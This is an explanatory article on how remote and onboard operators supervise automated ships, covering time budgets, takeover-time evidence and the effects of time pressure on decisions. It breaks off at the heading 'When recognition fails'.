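# Human-automation interaction and decision delays in time-critical maritime emergencies

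## How people supervise automated ships

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people and automatic systems share a task and pass control between them. At sea, that task is mostly navigation. Autopilots steer most merchant ships across open water, and a small but growing number of ships can also detect traffic, plan a course around it or sail with nobody aboard. Nearly all of these ships have a human operator, on the bridge or in a control room ashore, who must step in when the automation cannot handle a situation. Most voyages do not depend on the operator stepping in, but when a collision or grounding is only minutes away, the outcome depends greatly on how soon the operator gives the right order.

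### From hazard to safety

In a hypothetical emergency, a small cargo ship is crossing a fjord at 12 knots with no one on its bridge. An operator in a distant control room is watching it and two other ships. A wooden fishing boat with its engine stopped lies one nautical mile ahead, five minutes away at the ship's current speed. A camera system detects the boat and an alarm sounds.

The operator has to notice the alarm and see which of the three ships it concerns. The operator then has to understand that the object is a boat, that it is not moving, and that the ship is heading straight for it. Next, the operator decides whether to slow down or turn, and to which side, and gives the order. The ship then has to respond. The rudder moves in seconds, but the hull takes much longer to swing, and stopping usually takes longer still. If this ship needs two minutes to turn clear, the operator has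 three minutes for the earlier steps.

Those three minutes are the time available, which runs from the alarm (or the first visible sign, if no alarm sounds) to the last moment at which an order can still prevent the accident. The time needed is how long the operator takes to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and give the order. A decision is delayed if it comes after the time available has run out. It is poor if the order would not remove the danger even if given in time, or would create a new danger. For example, an operator who turns the ship to port within twenty seconds, into the path of a ferry, has made a poor decision without delay. If the operator instead spends three and a half minutes checking cameras before ordering the correct turn to starboard, the order comes too late to prevent a collision. Designers need to distinguish delayed decisions from poor ones because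 a change that hurries the operator can reduce delay but produce more poor decisions.

After an accident it can be hard to establish which step failed. On 10 March 2025 the cargo ship Solong, on autopilot at 16 knots, hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber on the English coast. One of Solong's crew died. The captain, who was on watch, told the court that he had identified the risk 8 nautical miles away, half an hour before impact, and had watched the tanker by eye from about 3 miles. He said he chose to wait until 1 mile, a little under four minutes out, before turning, then tried and failed to switch to manual steering, which left him half a mile away with just under two minutes to go. The judge, Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, rejected this account as highly implausible. He thought it more likely that the captain had kept no proper lookout and had not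 noticed the tanker until impact, or too late to matter. One of his reasons was that the captain did almost nothing for a full minute after the collision, which is more consistent with surprise than with having expected the impact. There was half an hour to act on either account, but if the captain's is true, he understood the danger, decided late and failed to carry out the turn, whereas if the judge's is true, he never noticed the tanker in time.

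### Autopilots, bridges and control rooms ashore

An ordinary autopilot compares the ship's heading with the one the officer has set and moves the rudder to correct any difference. More elaborate versions follow a planned line on an electronic chart. Neither kind checks whether the way ahead is clear, so either will stay on course toward a tanker in its path. On a modern ship, the autopilot is part of an integrated bridge, where the officer on watch still makes the decisions. A common set of screens shows data from radar, the electronic chart, satellite positioning and AIS (the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course), and alarms warn of a close approach or a failed sensor.

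Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide for shipowners from the marine insurer West P&I, treats all of this as conventional ship equipment. Crossley's test is whether the automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. The test is sensible for insurance declarations but less useful for judging delay, since Solong counted as a conventional ship and its captain still had to watch a machine steer and step in when necessary.

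An autonomous ship, called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) in official texts, can carry out some or all of its navigation without human input. The people who supervise it often work in a remote operation centre ("shore control centre" in older papers), which is a control room, usually ashore, from which they monitor or steer ships. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes work that ranges from passive monitoring to direct remote control. The same person may therefore monitor a ship for hours and be steering it a minute later.

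Massterly, a joint venture of the Norwegian companies Kongsberg and Wilhelmsen, runs one of the best-known centres, at Horten on the Oslofjord, which supervises three vessels. Kongsberg reports that the container ship Yara Birkeland sails between a Yara factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik. The cargo vessels Marit and Therese cross between Moss and Horten for the grocery company ASKO. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the centre gained approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, moved to two vessels per operator in October 2025, and began a trial with three in February 2026.

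The Horten trial, with one operator for three ships, does not yet match the imagined fjord crossing, because only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. Kongsberg Maritime says that job covers power management, ballast water and deck machinery. Navigators and captains were still aboard in the summer of 2026, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinates much of this work. Marit, built to cross the fjord without a crew, was sailing with two people while it waited for final approval. The trial is therefore good evidence about supervising machinery from a distance, but it provides little evidence about avoiding a fishing boat, where the time margin will usually be much shorter.

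Survey and inspection vessels, which are smaller and carry no cargo, have gone further:

- Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, works with nobody aboard.
- The Norwegian company Nordic USV controls its vessel Kuling from Bergen without an escort boat, and had completed about 10,000 nautical miles of uncrewed operations in 2026 when Ocean Autonomy's *Uncrewed maritime operations accelerating rapidly across Norwegian ocean technology sector* (2026) appeared.
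- Ocean Infinity runs several uncrewed vessels at once from one centre ashore for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where operators monitor and intervene when required. This is the company's own description, by Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*.
- In Singapore the OMS Group opened a centre in September 2026 for vessels that survey cable routes, and MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) notes that it employs certified master mariners as pilots.

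The number of crewless and remotely operated ships is still limited, though more trials are succeeding, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), an announcement from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping.

The commercial case for automated ships depends largely on having one person supervise several of them. Moving navigators ashore saves little if each ship still needs its own, and the industry expects a shortage of officers. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes the change from one operator per vessel to one operator for several as already under way. In the system that SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing, the crew ashore normally sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, an alarm sounds and the screens switch to a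 full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew ashore takes responsibility for some of them.

In December 2025, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues wrote in *Foundation models on the bridge* that most centres still had one operator per vessel, and that they knew of no published demonstration of one person robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) found in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* that performance in simulated interventions fell when operators supervised three vessels. In May 2026, SINTEF and its partners managed several vessels as one fleet in the Oslofjord. SINTEF takes this as proof that the approach is feasible in real conditions, but its account gives no measurements of how the operators performed.

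The radio link is another reason to keep people aboard. For Dutch inland shipping, the research institute MARIN advised that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback. A fallback is an action the ship takes by itself, such as holding position, when nobody intervenes in time.

### The IMO's four degrees of autonomy

The most familiar way to classify these ships comes from the IMO's review of its safety treaties, finished in 2021. The IMO needed rough categories to find out which existing rules would obstruct autonomous ships or fail to cover them. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists the categories as follows.

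| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers on board, helped by automated processes and decision support; some operations may run unsupervised at times | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not specified |

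When the IMO introduced its numbered degrees of autonomy in 2018, it said they were not a hierarchy and noted that a ship might operate at more than one of them during a single voyage.

The degrees mostly record where the people are, which seriously limits their use in studying late decisions. A ship at degree three might need someone to steer it by joystick for the whole voyage, or it might steer itself for days while someone ashore glances at a map. The operator's state of mind when an alarm sounds would be very different in the two cases. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that regulators have already moved on from the scheme. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code for cargo ships, works function by function. The ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or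 remotely operated, which person or software performs each one, and who supervises it and from where. An assessor can use this list to see what the operator will be doing when something goes wrong.

### Levels of automation

Human-factors research had its own scale long before the IMO took up the subject. Sheridan and Verplank proposed it in 1978, and Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, still treat it as the starting point for autonomous ships. It has ten levels. Applied to avoiding a collision, they run like this:

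1. The computer gives no help, and the operator does everything.
2. The computer lists every possible manoeuvre.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one manoeuvre.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. The computer allows the operator a limited time to veto the manoeuvre, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the operator afterwards.
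8. The computer acts, and informs the operator only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the operator only when its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and the operator has no part in it.

If the operator has not answered, a ship at level 5 carries on towards the fishing boat, but a ship at level 6 turns anyway. From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of a manoeuvre only after it has begun, if at all, and may then have to judge quickly whether it was a good one.

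A single scale does not describe real ships well, because they automate some parts of a task heavily and other parts hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the task into four stages: sensing, analysing, deciding and acting. In this model, each stage can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. On a ship, radar and cameras do the sensing, and software that predicts how close another vessel will pass does some of the analysing. A system that proposes or selects a new course does the deciding, and an autopilot does the acting. The MASS Code makes the same division in its definition of a "control action". The level of automation is therefore how much of these four stages the machine does instead of the operator.

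Solong's autopilot automated much of the action stage and none of the decision stage. A ship that avoids traffic by itself automates all four stages, at least in the conditions its designers planned for. The stages correspond roughly to the operator's own steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and ordering, so in normal running each stage given to the machine saves the operator a step. But in an emergency that the machine cannot handle, the operator has to take over all the steps at once, without having followed the events that led up to it. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. For example, people who only watch tend to become less alert.

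### Situation awareness, handover and takeover

At that moment, the operator has to regain what is usually called situation awareness. It has three parts: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives an echo on the radar, understands that it is a drifting fishing boat, and foresees that the ship will reach it in five minutes. An operator can have the first part without the other two, and correct data on the screen does not guarantee any of them.

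The MASS Code's definition also includes the condition of the ship's own systems, which matters because the operator of an automated ship has to keep track of them as well as the sea. The operator has to know the control system's current state, called its mode, such as autopilot or manual steering, because the mode determines what an input does. Someone who turns the wheel while the autopilot still controls the rudder may hit another ship despite understanding the traffic perfectly.

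An intervention is any switch of control from the automation to the operator, and it can be a handover or a takeover. In a handover, the automation signals the operator to take control because it has detected a situation it cannot handle. In a takeover, the operator notices the problem first and takes control without being prompted. Zhang and colleagues describe two supervising roles that closely match this distinction. A backup operator follows the incoming navigational information and judges whether to take control, while a passive operator stays on standby until the system sends an explicit request for help. Many papers call both kinds of intervention a takeover.

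In a handover, even an attentive operator starts late if the automation is late to detect that it cannot handle a situation. A takeover depends on the operator watching closely enough to notice a problem that has triggered no alarm, with no signal to show when the available time starts to run. On the judge's finding, Solong needed a takeover, but nobody took over. A centre that gives one person several ships, and shows little of each until an alarm sounds, relies almost entirely on handovers. That may be reasonable if the automation reliably detects the situations it cannot handle.

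### Three causes of delay

The MASS Code says that operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume control, and that they should be able to understand and interpret the information the system provides. It does not specify how much time is "ample". A competent operator decides late or wrongly for three main reasons, which correspond to these requirements. The operator may have too little information, because the cameras, radar and radio link deliver less than a person on the bridge would see, hear and feel. There may be too little time, because the alarm came late or the ship responds slowly. Or the operator may not know what the automation is doing, and give an order that the ship will not carry out in its present mode. These problems also make each other worse. An operator who lacks information spends time looking for it, and one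 who has misread the mode may use up the remaining time before discovering the mistake.

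## Calculating the time available and the time an operator needs

Designers can check whether an operator has "ample time" by drawing up a time budget, which compares the time available with the time needed. The time available depends on distances and speeds, which engineers can measure fairly well. The evidence on how long operators need is much thinner, and a lot of it comes from captains' memories and research on cars.

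### The time-budget formula

The time available depends on how far away the hazard is at the alarm, how much of that distance the avoiding manoeuvre will use up, and how fast the gap is closing. If the operator is ashore, any delay in the data link comes off the result:

> time available = (distance at the alarm − distance of the last effective manoeuvre) ÷ closing speed − link delay

In the fjord example, the alarm sounds when the fishing boat is 1 nautical mile away. The ship needs two minutes to turn clear and covers 0.4 nautical miles in that time, so the last effective manoeuvre has to begin 0.4 nautical miles from the boat. At 12 knots, the ship covers the 0.6 nautical miles before that point in three minutes.

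The distance at the alarm depends on the sensors' range, the object's size, the weather and the threshold the designers set. The calculation should use the distance when the alarm reaches the operator, because the gap keeps closing while software processes the sensor data. Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models, AI models that interpret both images and text, on harbour scenes that included hazards such as fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding that slower ones showed. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the gap shrinks by about 150 metres in ten seconds, which is a small loss if the alarm then identifies the hazard.

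If no alarm sounds, the calculation starts from the distance at which the hazard first became visible. Solong's captain put that distance at 8 nautical miles, which would have left him 26 minutes even if his ship had needed a mile to turn clear.

Closing speed is the rate at which the distance between a ship and a hazard shrinks. For a ship heading straight towards a rock or an anchored vessel, it equals the ship's own speed. Two ships travelling at 15 knots close at 30 knots if they meet head-on, and at about 21 knots if they are on collision courses at right angles. A ship at 15 knots overtaking another at 12 closes at only 3 knots. An alarm that always sounds at the same distance therefore gives the operator roughly ten times as long when overtaking as when meeting head-on.

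The distance of the last effective manoeuvre is the hardest term to determine because it depends on what the operator orders. IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, which the organization recommends for ships of 100 metres or more built since 2004, set limits for the two basic orders. With the rudder hard over, a ship should travel no more than 4.5 times its length along its original course by the time it has turned 90 degrees. With the engine at full astern, it should stop within 15 lengths, or 20 for some very large ships. A 200-metre ship that just meets these limits travels 900 metres ahead while turning and 3 kilometres while stopping.

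In open water, a ship can usually still turn after it is too late to stop. Suppose the ship in the fjord is 100 metres long and only just meets the standard. It needs 1,500 metres to stop, or about 0.8 nautical miles. The operator has just under a minute after the alarm to order a stop, but three minutes to order a turn. An operator who takes ninety seconds to decide on full astern is too late, although a turn at that moment would have worked. If the channel is too narrow for a turn, the designer has to assume that the operator has just under a minute.

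The IMO limits apply to trials in deep, calm water, with the ship fully loaded and running close to full speed. Ships turn more widely in shallow water, and wind or current can push them further towards the hazard, so a calculation based on trial results alone will often overestimate the time available.

The trials also involve only one ship. If two 200-metre ships meet head-on at 15 knots, a 90-degree turn takes at least two minutes at the IMO limit, and the other ship covers at least another 900 metres in that time. Together, these distances come to about one nautical mile, without any margin for passing at a safe distance. *A ship domain based method of determining action distances for evasive manoeuvres* (2018) accounts for that margin by combining a model of how the ship manoeuvres with a "ship domain", the area around a ship that its navigator wants to keep clear. The method gives the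 last moment at which a particular manoeuvre can still succeed. Good navigators act much earlier, and a common rule of thumb for the open sea is to give way at 5 to 8 nautical miles.

The link delay is the time pictures take to reach the shore plus the time orders take to travel back. At 30 knots a vessel travels about 15 metres each second, so a delay of a second or two hardly matters when several minutes are available. It matters more in a harbour, where the total time available may be under a minute. An interruption is much worse, because the vessel travels half a nautical mile in one minute at that speed, and if the link does not come back, the operator ashore can do nothing.

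### The response deadline and the maximum response time

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, turn the comparison into a condition that an approving authority could check. It uses two quantities:

- The response deadline is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself in a given situation.
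- The maximum response time is the longest that the operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act.

Supervision is safe if the response deadline is longer than the operator's maximum response time. For example, if the automation can keep the ship safe for five minutes after alerting the operator, supervision is safe when the operator needs at most two minutes to be ready, but not when the operator may be asleep in a cabin and need ten. Each ship function, such as navigation or power supply, has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship.

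Rødseth and colleagues suggest describing autonomous ships by these two times. They think this may suit approval better than levels based on which stages of a task the machine performs, because it shows when the operator has to be at the controls. Operators may have to stay there throughout, or may be able to leave either for short periods at their discretion or for a known period because the automation will alert them in time. A ship can switch between these arrangements during a voyage, for example by leaving the bridge empty on a calm night and fully crewing it in port.

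The condition works only if the automation can calculate its own deadline. Some automation can keep a ship safe for a while but cannot work out how long, so its operators have to guess when to come back. Even a calculated deadline depends on a prediction of what other ships will do. Rødseth and colleagues concede that it is generally impossible to know what a person at another ship's helm will do in a complex situation. If a vessel ahead turns towards the autonomous ship, the closing speed rises and the deadline comes sooner than the automation calculated.

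The response deadline can also come before the time available runs out, because the automation has to start its fallback by then and the fallback may need more room than the operator's best order. If the ship in the fjord stops when nobody answers, it has to begin stopping within one minute of the alarm, even though the operator could still order a turn up to three minutes after it. The designer therefore can't promise the operator three minutes to respond.

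For the maximum response time, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, suggest values for operators in different situations:

| Operator's situation | Maximum response time |
|---|---|
| Steering the ship directly | None |
| Overseeing the automation | Under 10 seconds |
| At the controls but busy with other work | Under 2 minutes |
| In a remote operation centre, possibly busy with other tasks | Under 2 minutes |
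| Elsewhere, possibly asleep | Under 10 minutes |

They call these values indicative and base them on experience from conventional shipping. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues gave response times of about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and about one minute for a crew that is awake but doing something else. An automated ship with a 15-minute deadline and a sleeping crew would therefore meet the condition with the 2020 figure but not with the 2021 one. The condition is sound, but an assessor needs measured response times to apply it.

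### A survey of ship's captains

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the few figures for merchant ships. It uses conventional ships as a stand-in for autonomous ones. From the captain's point of view, a ship under the control of a junior officer runs itself until the officer calls for help. The captain then arrives without knowing what is wrong or how urgent it is, much like an operator who has just heard an alarm.

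Forty-seven master mariners (officers qualified to command a ship) filled in an online questionnaire. Of these, 38 had answered emergency calls to the bridge, on average about 11 times over their careers. The most common reasons for the calls were collision threats (44%), technical faults (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%).

The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The highest estimates were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. Nine captains estimated 5 minutes for an emergency, and a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The captains' experience had practically no correlation with their estimates.

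Wróbel and colleagues then asked about two particular calls, the captain's most recent emergency and the most stressful one. Not everyone answered these questions.

| | Most recent emergency | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time budget | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Handover by the officer on watch | Effective in 32 cases, partly effective in 5 | Effective in 27 cases, partly effective in 9, ineffective in 1 |
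| Bridge alarms and messages | No help in 9 cases | Effective in 18 cases, partly effective in 8, ineffective in 11 |

On average the captains had about 7 minutes to spare in the recent calls and 5 in the stressful ones. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that some calls still came too late, which an average would not show. Captains most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful experience, although they must have dealt with such encounters many times. One explanation is that junior officers had waited too long before calling.

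Captains' ratings of bridge alarms are worrying for remote operation. In the most stressful calls, captains rated the alarms ineffective in 11 of 37 cases and the officer's handover ineffective in only one. The operator of a crewless ship has no officer to ask and must rely, at least at first, on information from the automation.

A designer cannot use any of these estimates unadjusted in the time budget for a remote operation centre. They include the captain's walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console does not have to make. The survey did not time the walk separately, so the designer cannot subtract it exactly. But a captain also gets a briefing from a colleague on arrival, and an operator without one may take longer to understand the situation. The estimates also end when the captain is ready to decide, so the designer still has to add the time to choose an action and give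 the order.

All the figures depend on recall. Captains may have rounded their answers or remembered themselves as faster than they were, and nobody checked the estimates against a ship's records. A captain who counted the minutes until impact also overstated the time available, because the ship needed some of those minutes to turn. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that their 47 volunteers are hardly representative of the world's captains. The average of about 3 minutes is therefore a reasonable first guess for someone who has to come from elsewhere on the ship, but a weak one for someone at a console.

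### Experiments on inland vessels and in cars

For operators who are already at the controls, an experiment by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels is more relevant. Christensen and colleagues report from its first results that takeover times of more than 20 seconds can be expected even in simplified scenarios. This is far less than 2.9 minutes, but Wróbel and colleagues point out that studies with results of around 20 seconds assume that the person taking over is already in the control room. Simplified scenarios also leave out much of what takes time in a real emergency, such as identifying an unclear radar echo or finding out which of several ships is in trouble.

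Twenty seconds is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a typical value. Even this minimum is twice the 10 seconds that Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow an operator who is overseeing the automation, so their figure may be too short. In a ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, the time limit, such as 20 or 60 seconds, materially affected how well operators took over.

Researchers have studied the same problem much more thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on it. In one large collection of results it cites, covering 520 takeover cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tended to take longer in heavy traffic or when occupied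 with a demanding task.

These times do not carry over to ships. A driver is already at the wheel, and these studies measure only the time to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, whereas an operator at sea has to understand the traffic before giving a useful order. Two findings from the car research are still relevant to measuring operators at sea. First, simulator times may not match real ones, since 1,143 takeovers that car manufacturers reported from real vehicles averaged only 1.14 seconds. Second, takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly but a minority taking much longer than the average.

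### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

In an emergency, the ship depends on one operator's response, which may be slower than the mean for a group. If a designer allows exactly the mean time and response times are spread evenly around it, half of all responses come too late. With right-skewed times, the proportion is a little lower because a few very slow responses pull the mean up, but it is still far too high. Liang and colleagues write that a time budget based only on the mean "risks underestimating the needs of slower responders".

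The design figure should instead be a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% or 99% of operators are ready. It also makes sense to read Rødseth and colleagues' maximum response time as a high percentile, because human response times have no true maximum. The choice of percentile depends on the consequences of a late response.

### A worked example

Two 200-metre ships are approaching head-on at 15 knots each, so they close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. The last effective manoeuvre must start when they are 1.5 nautical miles apart, which allows about a mile for the turn and half a mile as a margin. The link delay is small enough to ignore. If the alarm sounds at 4 nautical miles, the operator has (4 − 1.5) ÷ 30 hours, which is 5 minutes. If it sounds at 3 nautical miles, the operator has 3 minutes.

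To estimate how many operators will be late, the designer needs a distribution of the time they need. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, is a natural choice because it has no negative values and a long tail of slow responses. The mean time here is 2.9 minutes, from the captains' survey. The standard deviation of the logarithms, 0.5, is an assumption.

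The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the median, which is the mean divided by e raised to half the squared standard deviation: 2.9 ÷ e^(0.5² ÷ 2) = 2.56 minutes.
2. Find how many standard deviations the time available lies above the median on the logarithmic scale. For 5 minutes, this is ln(5 ÷ 2.56) ÷ 0.5 = 1.34. For 3 minutes, it is 0.32.
3. Look up how much of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. It is 9% for 1.34 and 38% for 0.32.

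The same steps give the results for other alarm distances:

| Distance at the alarm | Time available | Operators who are late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 3 minutes | 38% |
| 4 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 9% |
| 5 nautical miles | 7 minutes | 2% |
| 6 nautical miles | 9 minutes | 0.6% |

Reducing the alarm distance from 4 nautical miles to 3 makes late responses about four times as common. The remaining 3 minutes still exceed the mean time operators need, 2.9 minutes, so a designer who compared only averages would accept an arrangement in which more than a third of operators are late. To have 95% of operators ready in time, the designer would have to allow 5.8 minutes, with an alarm at 4.4 nautical miles. For 99%, the figures are 8.2 minutes and 5.6 nautical miles.

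The time available also depends on the distance at which the last effective manoeuvre is possible and on the ships' speeds. If that distance is 2 nautical miles instead of 1.5, an alarm at 4 miles leaves 4 minutes, and the share of late operators doubles to 19%. If the distance stays at 1.5 miles but one of the ships is doing 10 knots instead of 15, the same alarm leaves 6 minutes and the share falls to 4%.

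The weakest part of the example is the assumed distribution of response times. With a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the share of late operators for an alarm at 4 miles drops from 9% to about 2.5%, and with 0.8 it rises to 14%. For an alarm at 3 miles, the share stays between 33% and 40% for all three values. The assumption matters most for designs that look fairly safe, because their safety depends on how many responses are very slow. The survey suggests that 0.5 may be too optimistic. The assumed curve implies that about 4 of the 47 captains would need 5 minutes or longer, but at least ten said they would, although rounding probably explains some of these answers.

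The mean of 2.9 minutes is just as uncertain. If the walk to the bridge accounts for one of those minutes, an operator already at a console needs 1.9 minutes on average. The share who respond too late to an alarm at 3 miles then falls from 38% to 12%, so removing the walk helps nearly as much as an extra mile of warning. A remote operation centre can resolve this uncertainty by timing its own operators, and it should do so before relying on any figure from a survey of captains.

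Research on cars suggests that an alarm can come too early, since drivers who get a request long before they need to act may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting the takeover time for each situation and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compare, the suggested budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This ratio does not apply to ships, because the car budget runs until the car reaches the point that its automation cannot handle, so the buffer must also cover the avoiding manoeuvre. The ship formula has already subtracted the time for that manoeuvre.

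The example also assumes that operators take equally long however much time they have. Car drivers generally respond faster when they have less time. In one experiment, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. If operators at sea hurry in the same way, fewer than 38% would be late for the alarm at 3 miles, though some of the faster decisions might be poor. The surveyed captains took about as long in their most stressful calls (3.1 minutes) as in their most recent ones (3.2 minutes). Wróbel and colleagues think this is because captains hurry to every call and learn how urgent it is only when they reach the bridge.

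## What time pressure does to the operator's decision

A short deadline can make a decision worse as well as late. An operator who sees that little time remains may order a turn before checking where it leads, or may watch one boat so closely that they miss another. Experienced navigators are partly protected because they often recognise what to do without comparing options. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly outside shipping. The main maritime evidence is a simulator experiment with 32 people, which shows fairly clearly that short deadlines make operators late but is much less clear on whether they also make operators choose badly.

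### Trading accuracy for speed

People make more mistakes when they have to answer faster and take longer when they try to avoid mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The usual explanation is that a person collects evidence for each choice until the balance reaches a threshold, and then acts. Under time pressure people lower the threshold, so a short run of misleading evidence is more likely to lead them to the wrong choice.

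The standard mathematical version is the drift-diffusion model. The balance of evidence between two choices starts at zero and drifts towards the correct one at a rate *v*, with random variation of size *s* on the way. The person decides when the balance reaches *a* in either direction. This gives:

> share of wrong decisions = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2av ÷ s²))
>
> mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av ÷ s²)

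Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With *s* set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the results look like this:

| Threshold (*a*) | Quality of evidence (*v*) | Mean decision time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 12% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate by 10 percentage points. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds almost as much time but cuts the error rate by less than 2 points, so an operator who waits for near-certainty gains very little accuracy for a long delay. In the last row, the evidence is half as good as in the third, and the operator is both slower and wrong more often. This is roughly the situation of someone trying to identify a boat from a poor camera picture.

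The model fits two-choice laboratory tasks that last about a second and present the evidence to the participant. An operator at sea has to look for evidence and usually has more than two choices. The numbers therefore illustrate the shape of the trade-off but cannot predict how long a decision will take on a ship.

The threshold also depends on the consequences of a mistake, which an employer or customer can change. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (2026) describes the contract for automated ferries on the Norwegian Lavik–Oppedal route. The ferry company must log every manual override and may face penalties of up to 240 million kroner if it misses its automation targets. From 2027, the ferries must complete at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, without human intervention. By 2034, the targets are 80% of departures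 and 20 consecutive days.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who researches safety management at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), expects crews to act when the danger is clear, but he worries that penalties will raise the threshold for taking control when it is uncertain. He gives no measurements to support this prediction, but it is what the model would lead one to expect. If an unnecessary intervention costs money and waiting seems free, people will wait for more evidence. At first, crews can intervene many times without missing the target for departures. The target for consecutive days is stricter, because after an intervention on the fifth day the previous four no longer count.

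### Narrowed attention

Pressure also affects which evidence people look at. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues as stress rises. A little narrowing helps because it removes distractions, but with more stress people also miss cues they need. For example, an operator may follow the nearest boat on the radar without noticing that the ship is turning towards shallow water.

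Even without stress, people often fail to notice something unexpected while they attend to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews cases in which doctors missed findings on scans or overlooked a further condition after making a first diagnosis. Similarly, an operator at sea who has found one hazard may stop looking for others. Hults and colleagues also point out that most studies of the effect use laboratory tasks with little connection to real work.

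In a simulation of autonomous ferry supervision, researchers put a gorilla among the passengers, and 16 of the 32 participants did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked straight at it. Navigators did no better than video gamers, and people supervising three ferries were more likely to miss the gorilla than people supervising one. A gorilla on the passenger deck is irrelevant to navigation, so operators would presumably miss an approaching boat less often. Still, designers can't assume that an operator has noticed a hazard because it was on the screen, or even because the operator looked at it.

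### Recognition-primed decisions

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they had decided what to do at difficult fires. The researchers expected to hear how the commanders had weighed one option against another. Most of the time, the commanders had not compared options at all. Klein called what they did recognition-primed decision, and it works in three steps:

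1. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar type. This brings to mind which details matter, what should happen next and what people usually do about it.
2. The expert imagines carrying out that usual action.
3. If it would work, the expert does it. If it has a flaw, the expert adjusts it or tries the next action that comes to mind.

An expert under time pressure takes the first option that works, which may not be the best one. For example, a navigator at night who sees both the red and green sidelights of a ship dead ahead recognises a head-on meeting. The collision regulations require both ships to turn to starboard. The navigator imagines the turn, checks that there is no shoal or third ship on that side, and gives the order. Comparing every possible change of course and speed would take much longer and would nearly always lead to the same turn.

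Recognition partly avoids the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a familiar pattern provides strong evidence quickly if the pattern is reliable. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Ordinary traffic meets both conditions, because an officer sees many crossings over a career and finds out within minutes whether each turn was large enough.

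### When recognition fails

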